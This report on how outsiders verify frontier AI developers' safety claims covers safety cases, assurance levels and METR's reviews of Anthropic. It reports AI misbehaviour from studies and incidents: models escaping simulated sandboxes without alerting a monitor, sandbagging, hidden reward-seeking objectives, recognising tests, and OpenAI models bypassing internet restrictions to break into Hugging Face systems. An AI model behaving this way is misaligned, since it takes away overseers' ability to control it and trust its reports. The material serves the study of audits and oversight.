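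They propose adding evidence from model internals to the existing voluntary testing. To support a claim that a model refuses requests for detailed help with biological weapons, the developer would first supply a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether a prompt is such a request. The developer would then replace the activity in parts of the network with activity from another input, to find which parts cause the refusal. Finally, it would compare the model before and after safety training, to show that this mechanism came from the training. An independent checker would repeat these steps in a sealed computing environment, within a fixed computing limit such as one day on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

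The pilot accepts only claims that a model reliably does something in a given context, which a checker can score on examples. It would therefore not test the claims that most need testing, such as "The model has no hidden objective." The pilot could improve understanding of why a model refuses, and might show whether checkers can reproduce such evidence, but the claims in the bottom half of the table would remain largely unresolved.

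Interpretability is also immature. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons, so the concepts overlap and are hard to separate. Seth and Sankarapu cite studies in which sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating them, did worse than simple probes or even random baselines. They think the first stage of their pilot is feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but not yet for the largest models.

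In one set of experiments, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers and falsely flagged 1% of honest ones. But if only one answer in 10,000 were deceptive, about 99 of every 100 alarms would be false. A developer could also train a model to satisfy the probe without making the model safer. Seth and Sankarapu hope that agreement among different methods will make such gaming harder. If the pilot fails, they want governments to ask developers to prove narrower claims, which seems wiser than accepting weak proof of broad ones.

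### Testing with and without safeguards

Evaluators also need to separate what a model could do from what its safeguards let it do. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report both, and illustrate this with four models that were no longer new when the paper was published. They measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions too harmless to trigger refusals, then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to make a chemical weapon.

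| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 look equally dangerous if only their knowledge is tested. A test of refusals alone would show o1 as similar to the two models below it, even though o1 would be more useful than either to an attacker who got past its safeguards or stole its weights. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions without safeguards, so the knowledge scores are only a proxy for what those versions could do. Developers can supply such versions, as OpenAI did for SecureBio, and can also let testers switch off one layer of protection at a time.

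### What a safety case adds

A developer can argue that a model is safe from misuse either because it lacks the dangerous ability or because safeguards prevent people from using that ability. AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* describes how Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI moved from the first argument to the second for biological weapons during 2025. Neither a high score on a biology test nor a high refusal rate is now enough to show whether a model is safe from misuse.

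A safety case starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, breaks it into smaller claims, and gives the evidence for each. A case that a public model won't significantly help extremists make a biological weapon might need all of the following:

| What has to be true | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards stop dangerous requests, even disguised ones | Sustained attacks by skilled testers |
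| The safeguards run on every product that offers the model | Deployment records |
| Extremists can't steal the weights | Security audits |
| The company would find and fix a new way round the safeguards | Monitoring records and past response times |

Only the top row is about the model's outputs, so test scores alone would leave the other rows blank. AI Lab Watch judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had published decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, but not a complete safety case. It also found some companies' security claims dubious. Anthropic has since moved closer to the safety case format. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, sets out a threat model and the specific pathways by which the model could cause harm.

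Writing out the argument also exposes assumptions about how safeguards combine. If a model wrongly answers 2% of dangerous requests and a classifier misses 1%, only one in 5,000 gets through both, provided the failures are independent. But a disguise that gets a request past the model may well get it past the classifier too, in which case the true figure could be close to 1%.

A developer can also argue that a model would be safe to use even if it had a hidden objective, because monitors and restrictions would stop it from causing serious harm. The developer then doesn't have to prove that the objective is absent, but the argument depends on the monitors working. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind UK AISI's findings, that many of the properties that let monitors catch a model misbehaving are weakening,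 some faster than they had expected.

In one of the institute's experiments, researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, which aren't counted as attempts, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The researchers tested a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions. Developers who base a safety case on monitoring therefore have to specify how strong the sandbox is and what the monitor can see.

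Supporters of safety cases point out that aviation and medical devices rely on similar arguments. Seth and Sankarapu reply that engineers in those fields know the common ways their products fail, and that physics or chemistry limits the conditions a product will meet. Developers of frontier AI don't yet know as much about how their models fail, so a safety case can leave out a danger that nobody has thought to test for.

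## What can an auditor establish at each level of access?

An auditor has to decide how much of a developer's safety case to check and how much to accept on the company's word. One auditor might query a model for three weeks while another spends two years inside the company, and both might report finding no serious problem. The two-year investigation deserves far more trust, but readers can't recognize that unless they know how each auditor worked. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed the AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to give readers that information.

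A level describes how confident the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that the safeguards are very poor. Accountants also distinguish degrees of confidence when they offer "limited" or "reasonable" assurance about a company's accounts.

### The four levels

The costs in this table are loose estimates by Brundage and colleagues, who stress how uncertain they are.

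| Level | Time and cost | Access to models | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 (limited) | A few weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Outputs, written reasoning and word probabilities from several versions of one system | Some honest mistakes | The company's account of its training and organisation |
| AAL-2 (moderate) | Months at least; $1 million or more | A partial view inside the key systems, with all safeguards removable | Negligence, cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving anyone |
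| AAL-3 (high) | Several years; several million dollars a year | Everything inside every model | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 (very high) | Continuous; several million dollars a year | As AAL-3, with a full understanding of the company's hardware and governance | Deliberate deception, as far as the monitoring technology can reveal it | That nobody has tampered with the chips or found an unknown way to cheat |

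At AAL-1, auditors run their own private tests for dangerous abilities and spend a limited time trying to break the safeguards, both with and without the safety classifiers running. They also read documents the company provides and interview a few key people. They learn a fair amount about one system but little about the rest of the company.

AAL-2 auditors use the company's documents as a guide but draw their conclusions from evidence they gather themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's internal tests to see whether it ran them as described, and they look for signs that a model is deliberately underperforming. They compare release checklists and records of decisions with what staff in several departments tell them. They are likely to find careless work but unlikely to find fraud carried out patiently in an area they didn't sample.

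At AAL-3, the lead auditor stays for years, brings in specialists and can look into anything. One important method is compute accounting, which tracks what a company's chips did. If the chips could have performed 100 units of work in a year and the logs account for 97, a hidden training run can't have used more than three units. This limits how large a model the company could have trained in secret, though it doesn't prove that there was no hidden run.

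At AAL-4, an audit's conclusions should hold even if a rich and determined organisation is trying to cheat, a standard taken from arms control. The United States and China would need this level of assurance if they agreed on common safety rules. Brundage and colleagues think governments would probably have to take part in the audits.

In January 2026, they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year if auditors standardised their methods and found ways to protect companies' secrets. They thought AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

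Practice appears to be behind that timetable. Fortune (2026) described Level 1 as similar to the outside testing that AI labs already used, but most outside testers have had less access than that. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) found that third parties still mostly test models through an API, which lets software send queries to a model. METR's three-week review inside Anthropic and its six-day review with Redwood Research inside OpenAI went deeper in places, but both were too short and narrow to match the months of broader work at AAL-2. Anthropic's chief executive has since committed the company to an ongoing arrangement, which AAL-3 would also require.

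### When every part passes and the whole fails

An auditor can accurately assess one part of a company, such as a single model, and still be wrong about the company by treating that part as enough to judge the whole. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error.

An audit can most easily mislead when the tested configuration differs from the one in use. A model's behaviour depends not only on its weights but also on the hidden instructions it receives, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, its memory and the threshold at which monitoring raises an alarm. A company can change any of these in an afternoon without changing the weights. It may also route some customers to different versions, or vary the routing by time of day. SecureBio tested early and updated versions of GPT-6.2 Astra that had almost the same name but very different refusal rates.

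At AAL-2, auditors can look for such a mismatch by sending the same prompts to the version they tested and to the public product, then checking whether the answers have the same statistical signature. Suppose a company sends a random 1% of its traffic to a version with weaker filters. An auditor who sends 300 queries has about a 95% chance of reaching that version at least once, but would still have to recognise it from a handful of answers. If the company gives the weaker version only to certain business clients, queries from the auditor's own account will never reach it.

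Brundage and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand the limits of these techniques for detecting changed weights, and have done little work on detecting changed instructions or filters. Cryptography and special hardware offer other ways to tie a test to the system in use.

Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse to write a complete hacking tool but write six harmless-looking pieces of it, each in a separate conversation. A model that behaves well as a chatbot might behave badly as an agent that can chain together dozens of actions. Conversely, strong controls may keep the risk low even when a model has worrying tendencies.

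An auditor may also pick the wrong model. Frontier developers keep many at once, including research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. In 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes this as part of a wider trend in which risks now emerge during development.

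Similarly, a company may protect its public interface well but store its weights carelessly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the safeguards the auditor tested.

For these reasons, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to judge the company as a whole, including its models, computing hardware and decision-making. An auditor would struggle to do all of this in six weeks. A narrower audit can still be useful if the report states what the auditor left out and readers don't apply the result to systems that nobody examined.

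### Does deeper access find more?

In early 2024, most audits of leading models relied on black-box access, which only lets auditors send queries to a model. They have to guess which inputs will make it fail. With the weights, an auditor can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a bad answer, look for the internal cause of a failure, and train the model further to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argued that auditors need this kind of access, and that they should also see material outside the model, such as its training data, documentation and the developer's own test results.

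*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) was more positive about black-box access, calling it the minimum for an informative audit. Queries are easy to repeat, carry less risk than deeper access, and work on any type of model. The paper also argued that the results reflect how the system would behave in practice, but this argument is weaker now that models often recognise tests. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) proposes that auditors train probes on a model's internal activity to see whether that activity differs between tests and real use, though a probe can't show whether the model acts on the difference.

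In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested in practice how access affects what auditors can establish. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes how they gave a model a secret aim. Developers often train models using a reward model, a separate program that scores answers. The researchers taught their model about a list of invented flaws in reward models, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit some of them. The model also exploited flaws on the list that it had not been trained to exploit. It had learned the general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

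Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had its weights and training data, and all three found the objective, using interpretability tools, behavioural attacks and searches of the data. The fourth could only query the model, and failed. This fits the argument of Casper and colleagues, but only one team had restricted access, and because it lacked both the weights and the data, we can't tell from the game which mattered more.

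Auditors did poorly in a later study of models that hide what they can do, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed on some tests. Another team had 160 person-hours to identify those two and could inspect the models' internal activity but not train them. It classified one of the five correctly, missing one underperformer and wrongly flagging the three normal models. With permission to train the models and another 80 hours, it classified two correctly.

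Deeper access was useful because it allowed training on a single correct answer, which restored the full performance of both models built to underperform. The training sometimes improved the other models too, which made it hard to tell which ones had been built to underperform. An auditor checking a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability mainly needs the restored score, and doesn't have to prove that the earlier score was deliberately low. The result may not carry over to real cases, because the researchers had built in the underperformance themselves and used tests with clear right answers.

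Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and to avoid confessing it. An AI investigator then examined each model with various tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58% by making the model continue raw text outside the usual chat format, while a helper model supplied many different prompts. The tools that read or altered the models' internal activity all did worse than the three best black-box tools, and one of these internal tools cut the success rate to 22.3%.

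*AuditBench* is good evidence that white-box access doesn't automatically lead to better audits. It doesn't show that ordinary access is enough, since public chat products generally don't let users bypass the chat format. The best tools also helped much less with models that had learned their behaviour from examples, and hardly at all when those models had the strongest training against confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and it often failed to use evidence its tools had found. Skilled people might do better with the same access.

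Neither of these experiments repeated the 2025 comparison between teams with different access, so the direct evidence still comes from one game with four teams. The case for access to training data, internal models and company records is stronger than that for access to weights alone, because an auditor cannot learn how a company stores its weights or what its staff run internally by querying a public model.

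### One claim at four levels

Suppose a developer says, "Our safeguards block help with biological weapons." The audits below are hypothetical, but they use the methods that Brundage and colleagues assign to each level of access.

The AAL-1 auditor gets a copy of the model for six weeks and sends it 1,500 varied requests that it ought to refuse. The model refuses them all, which implies a failure rate of at most 0.2% for requests of that kind. Skilled attackers also spend 200 hours looking for a way round the safeguards. The auditor could sign this: "The version we received blocked all our test requests, and our attackers found no general way past its safeguards in 200 hours." The auditor has only the company's word that customers get the same version with the same filters.

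At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the developer's biology tests, checks that the public model matches the tested one, and examines four of the products that offer it. On one of them, run by a partner company, nobody had switched on the classifiers, and the developer corrects this. The auditor can now sign this statement: "From March to August, the safeguards worked as described on the four products we sampled, after the developer repaired a fault in one." The auditor still can't rule out that a fifth product might have the same fault, or that staff might be using a stronger model with no safeguards.

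The AAL-3 auditor can see that internal model, train models further to measure what an attacker could get from them with the refusals removed, check who can copy the weights, and get an alert whenever someone changes a filter. After a year, the auditor could reasonably conclude, "The safeguards ran on every model capable of giving serious help, except for two lapses totalling nine hours, and our records rule out another large model." The auditor still relies on the monitoring system that produced those records.

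At AAL-4, the auditor's conclusion has to hold even if the company's leaders tampered with the records. The auditor might sign a statement such as, "No capable model ran without these safeguards on the company's hardware, even allowing for deliberate attempts to hide one." That statement could still be wrong if someone had compromised the chips before they reached the company.

None of these auditors could confirm the developer's original claim. It implies that nobody will get past the safeguards, but even a permanent auditor knows only which attacks have failed so far. Auditors with more access can examine more systems and rely less on the company's honesty. Finding a new jailbreak still takes skilled people and time at every level.

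### Costs and objections

Companies' most obvious worry is leaks. Auditors often need the evidence that a competitor or a foreign government would most like to steal, and an auditor who works for several developers could carry ideas between them. Charnock and colleagues add that people working on site will come across secrets unrelated to their task. They suggest vetting and supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and making them wait before they join a rival. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues think the auditor should count this against it, as financial auditors do.

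Auditors have secrets to protect as well, because a developer that sees the test questions can train its model on them. In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a pilot in which outside groups tested a Gemini Flash Lite model in a sealed environment that kept their questions from Google. The groups could not see the model's weights. An earlier trial, by Anthropic and UK AISI in 2024, had used only public material, including the old model GPT-2, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. The groups in the 2026 pilot included AVERI, a non-profit that Brundage founded to promote audits. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) points out that AVERI alone graded its part of the pilot and reported to Google in confidence, and that nobody published a safety score for Gemini. The pilot showed that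 both sides can keep their secrets, but the public learned little about the model from it.

Delay is harder to avoid. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before OpenAI released it, barely enough time for an AAL-1 audit. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so either the developer must delay the release or the auditors must start before the model exists. Charnock and colleagues favour continuous assessment, with public reports at least every quarter. They accept that this takes up staff time at the company, and suggest standard contracts and a dedicated contact person to reduce the burden.

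Audit fees are small compared with the cost of developing a frontier model, though they would be a bigger burden for a smaller company. Automation may lower them, but auditors may then spend the savings on more computing power for tougher tests. Legal risk could be a bigger obstacle than money. An audit firm has far fewer resources than a leading AI company, and one lawsuit over an unwelcome finding could ruin the firm. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors will therefore turn down the riskiest systems, which most need auditing. They propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow good practice.

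Companies can also improve whatever an auditor measures without making their models safer, and fixed standards soon become outdated when models change within months. Brundage and colleagues would fix the goals of an audit but let auditors choose and change their methods, with a public oversight body inspecting the auditors' work. Companies could then pick the auditor with the least demanding methods. As the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) suggests, a company can also give evaluators access without giving the public any useful information. A level that measured only access would reward the company anyway. The AALs partly avoid this by also specifying what the auditor has to do.

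Even a sound audit finding goes out of date. Krywko warns in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Brundage and colleagues would tie every conclusion to specific conditions, such as the model version, safety settings and products covered, and downgrade it automatically when one of them changes. They would review a company's governance once or twice a year, look again after each major training run, release or incident, and monitor the public interface continuously.

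A rule that an audit lapses when the model changes in a way that matters works only if everyone agrees on which changes matter. Accounting firms use thresholds to decide whether an error is large enough to affect the result, but AI auditors have no agreed equivalent. If every edit to a model's instructions cancelled its audit, no audit would stay valid for a week, but even a small edit can switch off a safeguard.

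## What have outside reviewers been able to check, and how independent are they?

METR's work at Anthropic is probably the best-documented case of outsiders checking a frontier developer's safety claims. METR published its first review of an Anthropic risk report in October 2025, and in autumn 2026 it spent eleven weeks studying the company's internal data. By then METR had access to far more information than at the start, but Anthropic still decided how much of the evidence to make public.

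### METR's reviews before August 2026

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 might act on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic rated this risk very low, and gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts of its report. METR acknowledged that its methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to game the review. METR again read the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covered Claude Opus 4.6, so it could also judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version.

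METR was more critical in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR (2026) thought the survey was too small and its answer options too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report, but it accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic then prepared changes to the report, and METR published an updated review beside the original. METR recommends reading the original review, which shows what Anthropic first submitted.

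### Two reviews of the August 2026 report

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company raised its rating of the catastrophic risk posed by misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model it had no plans to release.

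METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report on October 20. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight because they worked only from the internal version of the report. A reviewer who sees only the report can check whether an argument follows from the evidence presented, but can't tell whether the company left something out. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR made small edits after the company's comments but didn't change its conclusions.

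The August report also disclosed that Anthropic had run 133 million contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026 without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Outside testers would have struggled to discover this, because anyone testing the public product would have found the classifiers working.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on November 5. This time METR had the private version of the report and extensive internal data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

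Much of the disagreement was about how to describe a speedup close to a factor of two. The public report said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version added a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

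Anthropic's public wording was defensible, but it left out how close the estimate was. METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press). An outsider could discover this only by comparing the public and private versions.

### How fast was Anthropic improving its models?

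On the same day, METR published a longer study of its own, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR examined whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much of any speedup came from AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR committed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from August 12 to October 29, interviewed Anthropic employees about fifteen times, and studied data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

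Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR still got more access than it expected, according to Brinsa. METR saw internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models. It didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's records of how they performed.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, these scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, but it covered only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

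When METR included other developers' models in the calculation, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team said that a figure near 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised it. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup by October 2026, but Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this.

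Some of the internal evidence that METR saw through its better access was also weak. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated on average that the company's best internal model had sped up their personal output about twelvefold. METR gave this little weight, because a researcher who can prepare an experiment in an hour may still wait days for a training run.

The three autumn publications differed in both access and control:

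| METR publication | What METR could see | What Anthropic could do to the text | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, October 20 | The internal Risk Report | Veto it or redact any part | Made no redactions |
| Automated research review, November 5 | The private Risk Report and extensive internal data | Redact non-public information | METR says it describes every redaction that mattered to its conclusions |
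| Acceleration assessment, November 5 | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

### What can readers check after the redactions?

Anthropic let METR freely share its highest-level conclusions, but redacted most of the evidence that had persuaded METR of them. METR could disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

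Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. This reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research at Anthropic could help competitors speed up theirs. But a company could give the same reason for withholding almost any good evidence about its rate of progress. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

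The public evidence on benchmarks is compatible with both almost no acceleration and nearly a tripling, so METR's preference for a factor of around two depends partly on evidence that readers can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's honesty and its judgement on a question where experts with full access disagreed. METR said that readers must rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

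In September, Cotra said outside scientists should be able to read the evidence and form their own view on the difficult questions, though she accepted that they would have to trust evaluators like METR not to lie. She thought METR had come fairly close to this standard in its investigation of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems. The November assessment falls well short of it, although its conclusions may be just as sound.

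Cotra's argument also bears on independence. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, other scientists can tell which are competent, and a company will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one. When a company removes the evidence, people have to judge the evaluator by its reputation.

In the November publications, METR told the public that the August report had understated the acceleration, and Anthropic couldn't rewrite METR's conclusions. A finding of rapid progress puts Anthropic under pressure to slow down, but it might also please investors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. A second qualified team with access to the same evidence could check METR's judgement without publishing any secrets.

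### Evaluators inside the company

While METR was working on the assessment, Anthropic's chief executive proposed making such access permanent. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on every frontier developer to admit embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a company with access close to an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did.

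Amodei's essay also conceded a weakness in Anthropic's own reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the evaluators were to have the same access as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They could also publish their findings without the company's editorial control.

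*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site, reports that six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, received Anthropic hardware, a workspace and nearly the same access to internal tools as the company's risk-assessment teams. The arrangement began in October, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of the METR staff's risk analysis. The October 20 review came from an earlier engagement with less access, and Jurkovic and colleagues expected different terms in future.

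METR published its own approach to risk assessment on October 14, a day before Anthropic's announcement. Under this approach, METR can tell readers whether a company has redacted anything and whether the findings depend on the redacted material. This helps readers avoid mistaking an incomplete report for a complete one, but it doesn't give them the missing evidence, as the November assessment showed.

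Anthropic no longer has a veto, so it can't block an unwelcome report. It can still weaken a report by redacting the reasons for its conclusions, and in the November work it could also refuse requests for data. An evaluator who wants to keep working with the company has to consider how Anthropic will react to each report.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It names SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as further evaluators, and says Anthropic is in early discussions with others, including Hugging Face. Accenture has experience of large organisations, but also a commercial interest in Anthropic's success. In December 2025, the two companies announced a partnership to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude.

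### What other developers have allowed

OpenAI has allowed many outside checks, though most have been narrower than METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. METR (2025) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before release, and in 2026 it tested GPT-5.6 Sol on terms that gave OpenAI's staff approval over the published account. METR's *Updates* also lists a joint exercise in which one METR employee and one from Redwood Research attacked the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaving agents. They found new vulnerabilities, and METR had found several in Anthropic's equivalent system that March. The companies had reason to welcome this kind of finding because they could fix the flaws.

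OpenAI tried a different kind of review for gpt-oss, the pair of open-weight models it released in August 2025. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so OpenAI trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It then asked METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review the method. The reviewers saw a draft paper and some unpublished details, and each had an hour to ask questions. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

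OpenAI's account of gpt-oss shows how often it followed the reviewers' advice, which companies seldom reveal. But the reviewers checked the design of the experiments and didn't repeat them. They could say that OpenAI had chosen a reasonable method, but the results still depended on OpenAI carrying it out properly.

Competing developers have also tested each other's models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published the results in August. OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 declined to answer up to 70% of questions in some factual accuracy tests, while OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more questions but also made more mistakes. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude or OpenAI's o3 to help simulated users with harmful requests.

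A competitor has the expertise to test a developer's models and no commercial reason to flatter it. But developers are especially unwilling to show competitors their training methods or unreleased models, so cross-testing probably can't go much deeper than that exercise did. Each company also knew the other was about to publish a report on it, which may have made both more polite.

Google DeepMind and Meta have shown METR some of what they use internally. According to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, they joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot that assessed the risk from AI agents inside each company, rather than assessing one model at a time. Google DeepMind also hosted the sealed test of a Gemini model that August.

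Government institutes don't depend on AI companies for money, and their staff can draw on classified knowledge of weapons and hacking. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites for its customers. An attacker who combined these flaws with a way to hijack the agent could take over its session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. UK AISI had access to unreleased safeguards and to versions of the models without protections, and it sent more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in OpenAI's defences against biological misuse.

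These are good examples of testing that improved a product. The evidence that government testing is independent is weaker, because the institutes have mostly relied on voluntary access and the public often learns about their findings from the developer. A company gets credit for openness when it announces a flaw it has fixed, but it would have no reason to announce one it declined to fix.

### The case against METR

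Four days after Amodei's essay, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check. Gyges's most serious objection concerns social ties. METR has disclosed that some of its staff "have strong social ties to employees of AI companies", and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Accountants would normally have to withdraw from auditing people they had lived with or dated, and Gyges thinks METR's staff would probably fail a comparable test.

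Gyges also objects that METR is far too small. It had about 35 employees, only some of whom worked on evaluations, while Anthropic employed thousands. The November assessment partly supports this objection. Two and a half people worked on it for eleven weeks, or about 28 person-weeks. That was enough to study one question in depth, but it would not be enough to monitor a company of Anthropic's size.

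METR takes no payment from AI companies, but it accepts free tokens, which Gyges points out are the companies' main product and worth a great deal. Gyges also traces a $10 million grant to METR through the research organisation RAND to Coefficient Giving, a funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

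Finally, Anthropic can end the arrangement, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisor for writing a harsh report. Gyges ranks this objection last, but it may matter most. In the inequality for binding promises, METR raises the chance that outsiders detect a breach but can't impose a penalty for one. Anthropic could lower the chance of detection again by withdrawing access.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that evaluators may not want to offend a company they hope to work for. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, according to Karpf, and evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fraction of that will eventually apply for a job there. Karpf expects companies to capture their monitors unless a government backs the monitors with heavy fines.

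METR's supporters can point out that it rejected Anthropic's evidence in May and said in November that the company had understated how fast it was moving. In August, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help it hire and do without any single company's goodwill. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so losing access to one developer wouldn't end its work. Few people without ties to the industry currently know enough to find flaws in a frontier developer's risk assessment.

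These replies are fairly good evidence that METR says what it thinks. But in both of its 2026 reviews of Anthropic's claims about automated research, METR criticised the argument while agreeing that the risk was low or very low. Nobody yet knows how METR would act if it believed Anthropic was about to do something catastrophic, or how long it would keep its on-site access after saying so.

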